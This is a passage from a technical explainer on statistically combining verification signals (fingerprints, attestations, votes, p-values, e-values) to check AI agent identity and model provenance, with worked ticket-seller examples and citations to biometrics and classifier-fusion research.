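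Another option is imputation, which means filling the gap with an estimate. *To Impute or Not* (Dale, Singer and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of doing this on three sets of biometric scores. Imputation lets the verifier use methods that need complete data, but it conflicts with the product rule's main assumption. If the seller predicts a missing fingerprint score from the identifier and then multiplies the two, it counts the identifier's evidence twice.

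Impostors can also choose which signals to leave out. If the seller gives a missing signature a ratio of 1 and an invalid one a ratio of 0.11, an impostor does better to send no signature than to forge one badly. As impostors learn this, more false claims arrive unsigned. A seller who still uses last month's ratio will then overestimate how likely an unsigned request is to be genuine.

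## Theory: votes, vetoes and thresholds

A verifier can turn each signal into a pass or a fail and count the passes, instead of combining probabilities. It might require every signal to pass, at least one, or some number in between. Such rules are easy to run and explain, but they count strong and weak signals equally, so adding a weak test to a strong one can produce more mistakes than using the strong test alone. Weighting the votes or resetting the tests' thresholds removes this problem.

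### What a pass or a fail leaves out

A fingerprint score that barely reaches the threshold and one that far exceeds it both become a "pass". Suppose that 60% of genuine agents pass the ticket seller's fingerprint check clearly and 30% pass it narrowly, while 1% of impostors pass clearly and 9% narrowly. A clear pass then has a likelihood ratio of 60 and a narrow pass has a ratio of 3.3. A seller who records only "pass" has to use a ratio of 9 for both. For a request with the right name but no valid signature, the combined ratio is then 5.8, whereas recording the two kinds of pass separately would give 38 for a clear pass and 2.1 for a narrow one.

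Counting votes can also reverse the decision that averaging would give. Assuming both classes are equally probable at the start, Kittler and colleagues derive the majority vote from the sum rule by rounding each signal's probabilities to 1 for the more probable class and 0 for the other. If three signals give the claim probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05, a majority vote accepts it by two to one, although the average is only 0.36.

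*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) calculated the loss for a surveillance system with four identical sensors that report to a centre. Each sensor gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects 95% of real targets. Its readings have a bell-shaped distribution.

| What each sensor sends | False alarms at the centre | Detections at the centre |
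|---|---|---|
| Only its decision | 1.4% | 99.95% |
| Its decision and one bit for its confidence | 0.13% | 99.98% |
| Its raw reading | 0.1% | 99.98% |

The extra bit is 0 if the reading lies within 20% of the sensor's threshold and 1 otherwise. It recovers nearly everything the system lost by sending only decisions. A fingerprinting tool that reported "clear" or "narrow" along with its verdict would give a verifier the same kind of bit.

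Sensor networks reduce their data to decisions mainly for practical reasons. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) lists lower bandwidth, greater reliability and lower cost among the advantages of processing data at the sensors. Bandwidth is rarely the obstacle when a verifier checks an AI agent, but the verifier may still receive only decisions. A signature check returns only "valid" or "invalid", and a model vendor might be willing to confirm that an account sent a request without handing over its logs.

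Scores also take more work to use than votes. Tao and Veldhuis point out in *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics* that different ways of putting scores on a common scale lead to different decisions, and that a rule fitted to a small sample of scores can easily overfit it. For a pass/fail signal, the verifier needs to estimate only two percentages. Voting also limits the damage from a broken signal. The buggy attestation check that returned 0.001 in the previous section would count as one vote against the claim, however extreme its number.

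### AND, OR and m-of-n

Let t₁ to tₙ be the true acceptance rates of n signals and f₁ to fₙ their false acceptance rates. If the signals are conditionally independent, the AND rule accepts a claim with these probabilities:

true acceptance = t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ

false acceptance = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

The OR rule rejects a claim only if every signal fails, so it's easiest to calculate the probability of that and subtract it from 1:

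true acceptance = 1 − (1 − t₁) × (1 − t₂) × … × (1 − tₙ)

false acceptance = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

For an m-of-n rule, the verifier adds up the probabilities of all the combinations with at least m passes. With 2-of-3, there are four of them:

true acceptance = t₁t₂t₃ + t₁t₂(1 − t₃) + t₁(1 − t₂)t₃ + (1 − t₁)t₂t₃

The false acceptance rate has the same formula with f in place of t. If all n signals have the same rate t, the combinations with exactly k passes are equally probable, and the formula becomes the binomial sum

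true acceptance = the sum, for k from m to n, of C(n, k) × tᵏ × (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k signals out of n. This version is useful when the signals are many copies of one kind. For example, a verifier might plant several canaries, which are distinctive markers for an agent to read, and name an account only if at least m of them turn up in the model vendor's logs.

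The ticket seller's three signals give these results:

| Rule | True acceptance | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| AND (all three pass) | 68.4% | 0.03% |
| 2-of-3 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| OR (at least one passes) | 99.9% | 37.6% |

AND gives every signal a veto, so a genuine request is rejected if it fails any check. This happens to 31.6% of genuine requests, mostly because 20% of them have no valid signature. Under OR, an impostor only has to pass the easiest check. OR accepts 37.6% of false claims, mostly because the identifier alone lets in 30%.

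As a verifier adds signals, an AND rule rejects more true claims and an OR rule accepts more false ones. With ten independent signals that each pass 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, AND would accept only 35% of true claims, and OR would accept 65% of false ones. A rule that requires at least five of the ten signals to pass would accept 99.99% of true claims and 0.16% of false ones.

Two signals are not enough for this kind of improvement. Thomopoulos and colleagues prove that if two independent tests have the same error rates, no rule that uses only their passes and failures can accept more true claims than one test does at the same false acceptance rate. AND accepts fewer false claims than one test, and OR accepts more. To match one test's false acceptance rate, the verifier has to accept a random half of the claims on which the tests disagree, which amounts to believing one of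 the two tests at random. With three independent tests, the verifier can follow the majority. If each test accepts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, 2-of-3 accepts 99.3% of true claims and 0.7% of false ones.

### A threshold on the likelihood ratio

Suppose a seller wants to accept fewer than 1% of false claims without rejecting nearly a third of genuine customers. None of the three rules in the ticket table does both, but the seller could accept any request whose combined likelihood ratio is above 20. Three combinations qualify: all three signals pass (a ratio of 2,280), only the identifier fails (51), or only the fingerprint fails (28). The seller therefore requires a valid attestation and at least one other pass. This accepts 79.6% of true claims and 0.37% of false ones. Relying on the attestation alone would accept 80% of true claims but 1% of false ones.

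A vote that counts every signal equally cannot express this rule. A request with a good name and a good fingerprint passes two checks, and so does a request with a good name and a valid signature. An m-of-n rule has to accept both or reject both, although the likelihood ratio is 5.8 for the first and 28 for the second. Impostors can exploit this if they learn to forge the two easier signals.

Viswanathan and Varshney show that, under conditional independence, the best rule for combining passes and failures is always monotone, meaning that changing a failure to a pass can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. With four pass/fail signals, 168 of the 65,536 possible rules are monotone, and with five signals, 7,581 are. Only four of the 168 are m-of-n rules, so a verifier that considers only equal votes leaves out most of the sensible options.

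### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for equal votes is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) states it for a group that chooses between two options by simple majority. The theorem assumes that both options are equally likely to be right at the start, that the voters decide independently, and that each voter is right with the same probability p. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half.

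If three independent signals are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five such signals and 92.2% with eleven. If each signal is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 35.2% of the time with three signals and 31.7% with five, so adding signals makes the verifier less accurate.

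The assumption of a single accuracy p doesn't fit verification well. The ticket seller's identifier correctly judges 95% of true claims and 70% of false ones, so its overall accuracy depends on what share of claims are true. It's 82.5% if half are true and about 70% if only 1% are. The theorem also requires every signal to be equally accurate, which an identifier and a cryptographic signature clearly aren't.

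### Weighted votes

When voters differ in accuracy, a group can do better by giving the more accurate ones more weight. Shapley and Grofman use the example of five independent voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. A simple majority is right only 87.7% of the time, less often than one strong voter alone, because the three weak voters can outvote the two strong ones. If each strong voter has a weight of 1/3 and each weak voter a weight of 1/9, the group is right 92.7% of the time. The two strong voters decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the weak voters decides when they don't.

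Nitzan and Paroush derived the best weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), which considers groups such as a firm's heads of production, marketing and personnel, who share a goal but may differ in their ability to judge how to reach it. A voter who is right with probability p should have the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

The formula follows from the product rule. If a signal is right with probability p for true and false claims alike, a pass has a likelihood ratio of p / (1 − p) and a failure has the inverse. The verifier adds the logarithms of these ratios, +log(p / (1 − p)) for each pass and −log(p / (1 − p)) for each failure, and accepts the claim if the total is positive. A signal with p = 0.5 gets a weight of zero because it is no better than chance. A signal that is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so a failure counts as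 evidence for the claim.

Using base-10 logarithms, a voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 0.954 and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.176, so the stronger voter counts more than five times as much. Although each voter's weight depends only on their own accuracy, their influence on the result also depends on the other voters' weights. With three voters who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the third outweighs the first two combined, so the best rule is to follow the third alone. If the first voter's accuracy rises to 65%, any two voters outweigh the remaining one, and a simple majority becomes the best rule.

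A verifier that gives every signal an equal vote can also use the weights to decide whether to add more signals. In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove that adding two voters to an odd-sized group makes its simple majority more accurate if their combined weight is larger than that of the best existing member. The new votes can change the outcome only when the existing members are split by a single vote. For three voters who are each right 70% of the time, adding two who are right 60% and 65% of the time raises the majority's accuracy from 78.4% to about 79.6%, even though both are weaker than the original three. Adding two who are right 55% and 60% of the time instead lowers it to about 76.7%.

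For verification, each signal needs two weights, because a pass and a failure can differ greatly in strength. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, worked out this version for detectors with different rates of misses and false alarms. In the terms used here, a pass adds log(t / f) to the total and a failure subtracts log((1 − f) / (1 − t)). For the ticket seller, in base 10, this gives:

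| Signal | A pass adds | A failure subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| Behavioural fingerprint | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Attestation | 1.90 | 0.69 |

These weights are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios from the running example, so a vote that uses them applies the product rule to passes and failures. The fingerprint's two weights are equal because its two error rates are equal, which is the case Nitzan and Paroush's formula covers.

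Using their single weight for all three signals would mislead the seller. If half of all claims are true, the attestation is right 89.5% of the time and the fingerprint 90%, so the fingerprint would get slightly more weight. The seller would then rank a request with a good name and a good fingerprint above one with a good name and a valid signature, although the evidence for the signed request is almost five times stronger.

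A seller can use whole-number weights instead of logarithms. Giving two points for a valid attestation and one for each of the other signals, and requiring three points, produces the same decisions as the likelihood-ratio threshold of 20. Shapley and Grofman likewise observe that many different sets of weights lead to identical decisions in their examples. Rough weights are often good enough if they put the possible combinations of signals on the correct side of the threshold.

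The verifier still has to know each signal's error rates. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* notes that these are not readily available, and proposes estimating them by treating the system's own combined decisions as correct. A ticket seller using this method would not need to collect confirmed cases, but if the combined decisions are often wrong, the seller will learn the wrong weights.

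### When a weak test makes a strong one worse

Adding a second test can hurt verification even though it gives the verifier more information, as John Daugman shows in *Combining Multiple Biometrics*. He considers two independent tests, each set to the threshold where its two error rates are equal, and combines them with AND or OR. One of the combined error rates is lower than the stronger test's, but the other is higher than the weaker test's.

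Suppose the strong test has error rates of 1% and the weak one 10%. Under AND, an impostor has to fool both, which happens 0.1% of the time. But a genuine agent has to pass both, so the false rejection rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%. The two rates add up to 11%, compared with 2% for the strong test alone. OR swaps them and gives the same total. (Daugman's own example uses tests with error rates of 0.1% and 1%. In 200,000 trials, half of them with impostors, the strong test alone makes 200 errors and either combination makes 1,100.)

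This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If the tests' error rates are a and b, AND has a false acceptance rate of ab and a false rejection rate of a + b − ab. These add up to a + b, which is larger than twice the smaller rate, the total for the better test alone, unless the tests are equally good. A company that protects its service with cryptographic signatures and also requires a matching browser fingerprint could therefore turn away many more customers than impostors.

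The argument depends on counting both tests equally and leaving their thresholds unchanged. With weights of log 99 and log 9, the strong test always outweighs the weak one, so a weighted vote that treats the two errors as equally harmful follows the strong test. This brings the total back to 2%, which removes the harm but gains nothing from the weak test.

The verifier has to change the thresholds to benefit from combining the tests. Daugman says that under AND, the weak test's false rejection rate must be less than twice the strong test's equal error rate. This condition isn't strict enough to reduce the sum of the false rejection and false acceptance rates. If the strong test stays at its 1% equal error rate, and the weak test rejects 1.5% of true claims and accepts 40% of false ones, the sum is about 2.9%, compared with 2% for the strong test alone. To reduce the sum, the weak test's false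 rejection rate has to be below the strong test's equal error rate, and lower still if the weak test accepts many false claims.

The next table assumes that both tests' scores have bell-shaped distributions of equal spread. In the fourth row, the verifier relaxes the weak test until it rejects only 0.2% of true claims, and the test then accepts about 62% of false ones.

| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection | Total |
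|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test alone | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| AND, original thresholds | 0.1% | 10.9% | 11% |
| OR, original thresholds | 10.9% | 0.1% | 11% |
| AND, weak test relaxed | 0.62% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Adding the two scores' log-likelihood ratios | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The relaxed test would be almost useless by itself, but it catches 38% of the impostors who pass the strong test and rejects very few genuine agents. Combining the scores works much better, because a very good score on one test can then make up for a poor score on the other.

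Tao and Veldhuis generalize the reply by searching all pairs of thresholds for the one that accepts the most true claims at a given false acceptance rate. When the tests are independent, the best AND combination is never worse than either test alone, because the search can set an unhelpful test to pass everything. This guarantee applies to the error rates used in the search, so if the verifier estimated them from a small sample, the chosen thresholds may do worse on new requests. Daugman accepts that resetting thresholds helps, particularly for equally strong tests. When his iris-recognition method requires both eyes to match, it can allow up to 38% of the bits in each comparison to differ, which greatly reduces false rejections while keeping false acceptances extremely rare.

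Two replies to Daugman on a mailing list describe practical ways around the problem. In *Read two biometrics, get worse results*, Dan Geer (2005) draws a comparison with medical testing, where doctors screen first with a cheap test that misses few or no cases, then check the positives with a more expensive one that gives few or no false alarms. A website could likewise run a lenient identifier check on every request and use more demanding fingerprinting only on those that pass. Another participant, mheyman (2005), objected that Daugman's figures are correct only if the verifier accepts results on which the tests disagree. If the verifier instead answers "can't tell" when they disagree, the tests with error rates of 1% and 10% give a wrong answer for only 0.1% of claims and no answer for 10.8%. This works well if someone can investigate the undecided cases, but there might not be time for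 that during a ticket sale.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose a platform has to decide whether a particular account was behind an attack. A false accusation might lead it to close an innocent customer's account. If it misses the source, the attacker can continue.

Let A be the cost of a false accusation, M the cost of a missed source, and p the probability, given all the evidence, that the claim is true. Accusing the account has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and clearing it has an expected cost of p × M. The platform should accuse if the first is smaller, which means that

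p / (1 − p) > A / M

The left side is the posterior odds, so dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the threshold:

likelihood ratio > (A / M) × (probability that the claim is false before the evidence / probability that it is true)

The earlier threshold of 20 would therefore suit a platform where half of all claims are true and a false accusation is 20 times as harmful as a missed source. The table below gives the total harm from 1,000 claims, half of them true, if the platform has the same three signals as the ticket seller. The less harmful error counts as 1 unit.

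| Rule | Missed source 100 times worse | Equally bad | False accusation 20 times worse | False accusation 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 15,800 | 158 | 161 | **173** |
| Attestation and at least one other | 10,202 | 104 | **139** | 287 |
| 2-of-3 | 1,667 | **33** | 351 | 1,687 |
| OR | **238** | 189 | 3,764 | 18,816 |

Each rule is the best of the four in one column, so a verifier can't choose between AND, OR and a majority without deciding how bad each error is. When the costs or the base rate change, the verifier only has to move the threshold, and the weights of the signals stay the same. Shapley and Grofman likewise argue that if one option is more likely to be right, or if a group is reluctant to choose it, as with constitutional amendments, the group should require a special majority but leave the individual weights alone. Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and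 Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* also connects the best rule to the decision maker's preferences and biases, as well as to the advisers' competence.

Base rates matter as much as costs in this formula. In the earlier search among 5,000 equally likely accounts, the platform would need a likelihood ratio above 4,999 if the two errors were equally harmful, and above about 100,000 if a false accusation were 20 times worse. Three passes give a likelihood ratio of only 2,280, which is below both thresholds.

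Often nobody can quantify the harm of wrongly naming a company. The verifier can then use Neyman and Pearson's fixed limit on false acceptances instead. With a limit of 0.5%, it would again require the attestation and at least one other check to pass.

The consequences of an error also depend on what the verifier plans to do with the answer, so one investigation may need several thresholds. A likelihood ratio of 51 might be enough to ask a model vendor to check an account's logs, since a mistake would waste only an engineer's afternoon, but it would be far too low for naming the customer in public.

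## Theory: signals that share their errors

The product rule and the error rates given above for AND, OR and majority votes assume that the signals are conditionally independent. Often they aren't, because the same cause can make several signals wrong. A verifier that ignores this counts the same evidence more than once and assigns far too high a probability to its answer. It can avoid this by measuring how often the signals fail together, or by averaging related signals before multiplying.

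### Where shared errors come from

Suppose the ticket seller receives a request with a written message and runs two fingerprinting tests on the message, one for word choice and one for punctuation. If the customer wrote half of the message, both tests partly measure the customer's writing, and both may fail to recognize the agent. An impostor who pastes in a message from the genuine agent will probably pass both.

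Models can also share habits through distillation, the common practice of training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *TextSeal* that a student trained on watermarked text carries a detectable trace of the watermark. A verifier that checks both writing style and watermark might therefore find that both signals point to the teacher even though the student wrote the text.

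Credentials share errors when they depend on the same key. If a company signs its agent's requests and its agent card with one key, someone who steals that key can forge both.

Two good signals agree on most claims because both are usually right, so their agreement doesn't prove that they share errors. Suppose two conditionally independent tests each pass 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If half of all claims are true, the correlation between their results is 0.64. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, and for pass/fail tests a value of 0 means that one result doesn't help predict the other. To detect shared errors, the verifier has to measure the correlation separately for true claims and for false claims, and for these two tests it is zero in both groups.

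### What double counting does to the probability

A pass on the ticket seller's fingerprint test has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises a prior of 1% to 8.3%. If the seller runs the same test twice on the same data and multiplies the ratios, the combined ratio appears to be 81 and the probability rises to 45%. A third run would raise it to 88%, even though the repeats add no new information.

Most related signals are neither copies nor independent. If two tests have false acceptance rates f₁ and f₂, and their results on false claims have correlation ρ, then

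share of false claims that pass both = f₁f₂ + ρ × √(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂))

If two tests each accept 10% of false claims and their results have a correlation of 0.5, both will accept 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of false claims. A verifier that assumed independence would expect 1%. In the table, both tests are also assumed to pass 90% of true claims, with the same correlation.

| Correlation | False claims that pass both | True claims that pass both | Likelihood ratio of two passes | Probability after two passes (1% prior) |
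|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 81% | 81 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 83.25% | 26 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 85.5% | 16 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 87.75% | 11 | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 | 8% |

Even a modest correlation between signals removes most of the benefit of combining them. When the correlation is 0.25, two passes are worth less than a third of what the product rule would give.

Correlation can reduce some errors. Under AND, the two tests reject 14.5% of true claims at a correlation of 0.5, down from 19% if they were independent, because they more often fail on the same customers. Under OR, they accept 14.5% of false claims instead of 19%.

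Adding more tests can't remove an error they all share. Suppose the impostor holds a stolen key in 5% of false claims, and every credential check depends on that key. An AND rule over these checks will accept at least 5% of false claims, whether the seller runs two checks or twenty.

### When double counting changes the decision

Machine-learning researchers call signals "features" and the product rule "naive Bayes". The rule often makes good decisions even when the features are clearly related. Kuncheva and Hoare explain in *Error-Dependency Relationships for the Naïve Bayes Classifier with Binary Features* that the estimated probabilities can be badly wrong as long as the right class still has the highest one. The rule is optimal both when features are fully independent and when they are copies of each other. If the seller starts from an even prior and only wants to know whether a claim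 is more likely true than false, ratios of 9 and 81 lead to the same decision.

Kuncheva and Hoare also prove a limit on the product rule's extra errors for two pass/fail signals, when half of all claims are true and the signals depend on each other only among true claims or only among false ones. The rule's error rate then exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most 1.5 times the signals' covariance in that group. Covariance here is the amount by which the share of claims passing both tests differs from what independence would give. In the example above, 5.5% of false claims pass both tests instead of 1%, so the covariance is 0.045. If the tests were independent among true claims, the product rule would decide wrongly in at most 6.75 more cases per hundred than the best possible rule.

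The strength of the dependence between signals is a poor predictor of how much it reduces accuracy. Across 23 real datasets, Kuncheva and Hoare found almost no correlation (0.06) between the average dependence of the features and the accuracy of the product rule. Averaging over true and false claims can also hide the dependence, because positive dependence in one class cancels negative dependence in the other.

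This defence of the product rule is weaker for verification, where the threshold is seldom at even odds. Earlier, the ticket seller accepted requests with a combined likelihood ratio above 20, which meant requiring a valid attestation and at least one other pass. Suppose the seller now counts the fingerprint twice and keeps the same threshold. The ratio for an unsigned request with a good name and a good fingerprint rises from 5.8 to about 52, so the seller accepts it. The ratio for a signed request with a good name but a failed fingerprint drops from 28 to about 3, so the seller rejects it. The seller now unintentionally requires a good fingerprint and at least one other pass, and the false acceptance rate rises from 0.37% to about 3.1%.

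### Majority votes with shared errors

Condorcet's jury theorem also assumes that votes are independent. In *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003) derive the highest and lowest accuracy a majority vote can have without that assumption. They call these two extremes the pattern of success and the pattern of failure.

*Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, an earlier paper by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, shows how the extremes arise by listing all 28 ways in which three voters can each be right about six of ten objects. In the best case, exactly two voters are right about each of nine objects, and all three are wrong about the tenth. The majority vote is right 90% of the time because no object gets more correct votes than a majority needs. In the worst case, all three are right about the same four objects, and only one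 is right about each of the other six. The majority vote is right 40% of the time, less often than any single voter. If three voters of this quality were independent, their majority vote would be right 64.8% of the time.

Of the 28 patterns, 12 beat independent voters, 11 do no better than a single voter, and five do worse. A verifier can't use these counts to predict how well voting will work, because nobody knows which patterns are common in practice. In *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, Ruta and Gabrys (2002) consider it very unlikely that real problems will show the helpful kind of dependence, where voters tend to err on different objects.

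Counting votes in the same way gives the limits for any odd number of voters L that are each right with probability p:

highest accuracy = 2pL / (L + 1), or 100% if that is smaller

lowest accuracy = 1 − 2(1 − p)L / (L + 1), or 0% if that is larger

If three signals are each right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 85% in the worst case. With five such signals, the independent figure rises to 99.1% and the worst case falls to 83.3%. As the verifier adds more signals, the worst case falls towards 80%.

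It is tempting to check the signals in pairs and assume that low correlations make the vote safe. Kuncheva and colleagues' list contains a counterexample. They measure dependence with Yule's Q:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Here a is how often both voters are right, d is how often both are wrong, and b and c are how often only one or only the other is right. Independent voters have a Q of 0. In the worst pattern, every pair has a Q of 0.33, and the majority is right 40% of the time. But every pair also has a Q of 0.33 when all three voters are right about two objects, exactly two are right about six, and all are wrong about the last two. The majority is then right 80% of the time. So a verifier could know everything about how each pair of voters behaves and still not know how accurate the majority vote is.

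### Language models make the same mistakes

A verifier might ask several language models whether a text looks like Claude's and take a majority vote. It might also fingerprint a model by the mistakes it makes. How well either method works depends partly on how much different models' errors overlap.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

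| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

After allowing for other factors, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across different companies and architectures. Asking the best model from each of three companies therefore does not give three independent answers.

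Some of the agreement presumably arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, which random guessing doesn't account for. These shared errors are a problem for the verifier whatever their cause. The study also didn't test whether models agree when they judge who wrote a text, so its percentages can't be used to estimate the error correlation of a panel of models doing that task.

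For a fingerprint based on mistakes, the consequences can be large. Suppose a service claims to run a particular model that always repeats its own wrong answers, and the service gives the same wrong answer as that model on ten questions that it gets wrong. If the verifier assumes that another model would match each error one time in three, ten matches have a likelihood ratio of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. At the average agreement on Helm, the ratio is (1/0.6)¹⁰, or about 165. Two Llama models on the leaderboard, one a vision model related to the other, agreed on 97% of their shared errors. If the real alternative is a relative that close, ten matches are worth about 1.4, which is almost nothing. (All three figures treat the ten questions as independent of each other.)

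Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score résumés and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used different language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, but a genuine agent with an unusual style might similarly fail one model's check after another.

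### P-values and Fisher's method

To compute a likelihood ratio, the verifier must know how a signal behaves when a claim is true and how it behaves when the claim is false. Sometimes the verifier knows only one of these. A customer who has recorded thousands of answers from a model knows how that model behaves, but can't know how every model the provider might secretly substitute would behave.

The customer can still test the assumption that the model hasn't changed, called the null hypothesis. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. More formally, when the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value falls at or below any level ε with probability at most ε. The probability that the null hypothesis is true also depends on its prior probability and on how likely the result would be if the model had changed,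 so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true.

Fisher's method combines the p-values of k independent tests of the same null hypothesis into one statistic:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ)

If the null hypothesis is true and each p-value is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. The combined p-value is the probability that this distribution gives a value at least as large as X. Three p-values of 0.1, each weak evidence alone, give X = 13.8 and a combined p-value of 0.032. The verifier can't use their product, 0.001, as the combined p-value because a product of several numbers below 1 is often small by chance.

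*You've Changed* (2025) uses the method to combine tests on several features of a language model's text and detect whether someone has modified the model. The condition of independence is hard to guarantee there, since all the features come from the same text. If a verifier runs one test, enters its p-value twice, and rejects the null hypothesis when the combined p-value is below 1%, it raises a false alarm 3.6% of the time. With ten copies, it does so 15% of the time. (In watermark detection, Sander and colleagues combine the scores under two keys before calculating a p-value, and report that this works better than Fisher's method.)

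Fisher's method is better justified in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, where Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models were trained independently. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started training from independent sets of random weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The test requires access to both models' weights and has four steps.

1. The models consist of a stack of blocks, each with thousands of hidden units (small computing elements) whose order is arbitrary. For each block, the test pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other.
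2. If someone made one model by further training the other, the units mostly stay in place, so the first unit tends to pair with the first and the second with the second. If the models are independent, the pairing is random.
3. A rank correlation measures how closely the pairing follows the original order, and the test converts it into a p-value for the block.
4. Fisher's method combines the blocks' p-values.

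The fourth step requires the p-values to be independent, which Zhu and colleagues prove under their assumptions about training. This holds mainly because shuffling the units in one block, along with their connections, doesn't change the inputs or outputs of any other block.

Among 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs, the test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values close to zero. For Llama 2 and its derivative Code Llama, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. Code Llama's outputs differed more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two independently trained models did.

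An owner can hide a copy from this test by shuffling the copy's hidden units, which doesn't affect its outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that withstands shuffling and works across architectures. There is no proof that its p-values are exact, although they behaved as p-values should on the independent pairs.

Zhu and colleagues use "independent" in a narrower sense than in the product rule. They count two models as independent if each started from its own random weights, even if one was distilled from the other or both were trained on identical data. Such models could still make many of the same mistakes, so a large p-value from this test doesn't justify multiplying the evidence from the two models.

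### E-values

Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, study another measure of evidence that is easier to combine when signals are related. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. They interpret it as the payout from a 1-unit stake on a bet against the null hypothesis. The bet isn't expected to make a profit if the hypothesis is true, so a verifier who receives 50 units has good reason to doubt the hypothesis. When the null hypothesis is true, the e-value is c or more at most 1/c of the time. For example, it is 20 or more at most 5% of the time.

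Likelihood ratios are e-values when the null hypothesis is that the claim is false. The ticket seller's fingerprint has a ratio of 9 for the 10% of false claims that pass and 1/9 for the 90% that fail, so the ratio's expected value among false claims is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.

The average of several e-values is always an e-value, no matter how the signals depend on each other, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Vovk and Wang prove that if a valid rule treats all signals alike and assumes nothing about their dependence, any result it gives above 1 is at most the average.

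Products are different. If the seller multiplies two copies of the fingerprint's ratio, 10% of false claims get 81 and the rest get 1/81. The expected value is 8.1, so the bet makes a large profit even when the claim is false. With two tests correlated at 0.5, it is still about 4.6. If the signals are independent, the product is a valid e-value, and no other valid rule gives a larger result when every individual e-value is at least 1. (*Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) extends the use of products to some signals that tend to move in opposite directions.)

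Vovk and Wang also allow e-values to be multiplied when they are sequential, meaning that each bet remains fair given the results of the earlier ones. A gambler's returns multiply in the same way when all winnings are reinvested at new odds each round. For the two correlated fingerprints, passing the first test gives a ratio of 9. Among claims that passed the first test, the second passes 95% of true ones and 55% of false ones, so its ratio is only 1.7. Their product is about 16, the same as in the correlation table.

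A verifier that has only p-values can convert them to e-values before averaging. One valid formula is 1 / (2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5 and 0.0001 into 50. The conversion weakens the evidence, since an e-value of 5 guarantees only a p-value of 0.2. If two related tests gave e-values of 5 and 50, the average would be 27.5, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.036.

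### Grouping related signals

The most accurate remedy is to estimate the joint likelihood ratio from data. For two pass/fail signals, that requires only four percentages for true claims and four for false ones. A thousand confirmed false claims would contain about 10 double passes if the two fingerprints were independent and 55 if their correlation were 0.5, so a correlation that large is easy to detect. Systems that learn from scores can model the dependence directly. *Benchmarking Quality-Dependent and Cost-Sensitive Score-Level Multimodal Biometric Fusion Algorithms* (Poh, Bourlai and colleagues, 2021) compares several of them with alternatives such as a rule that switches between sum and product according to signal quality. But impostors change, so data from before a key was stolen won't show that two credentials now fail together.

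A verifier without enough data can group signals that have an obvious common source, such as one text, one key or one network connection, and use only the best signal from each group, chosen in advance. Picking the signal with the highest ratio on each request isn't safe. For the two correlated fingerprints, the ratio picked this way has an expected value of 1.4 among false claims.

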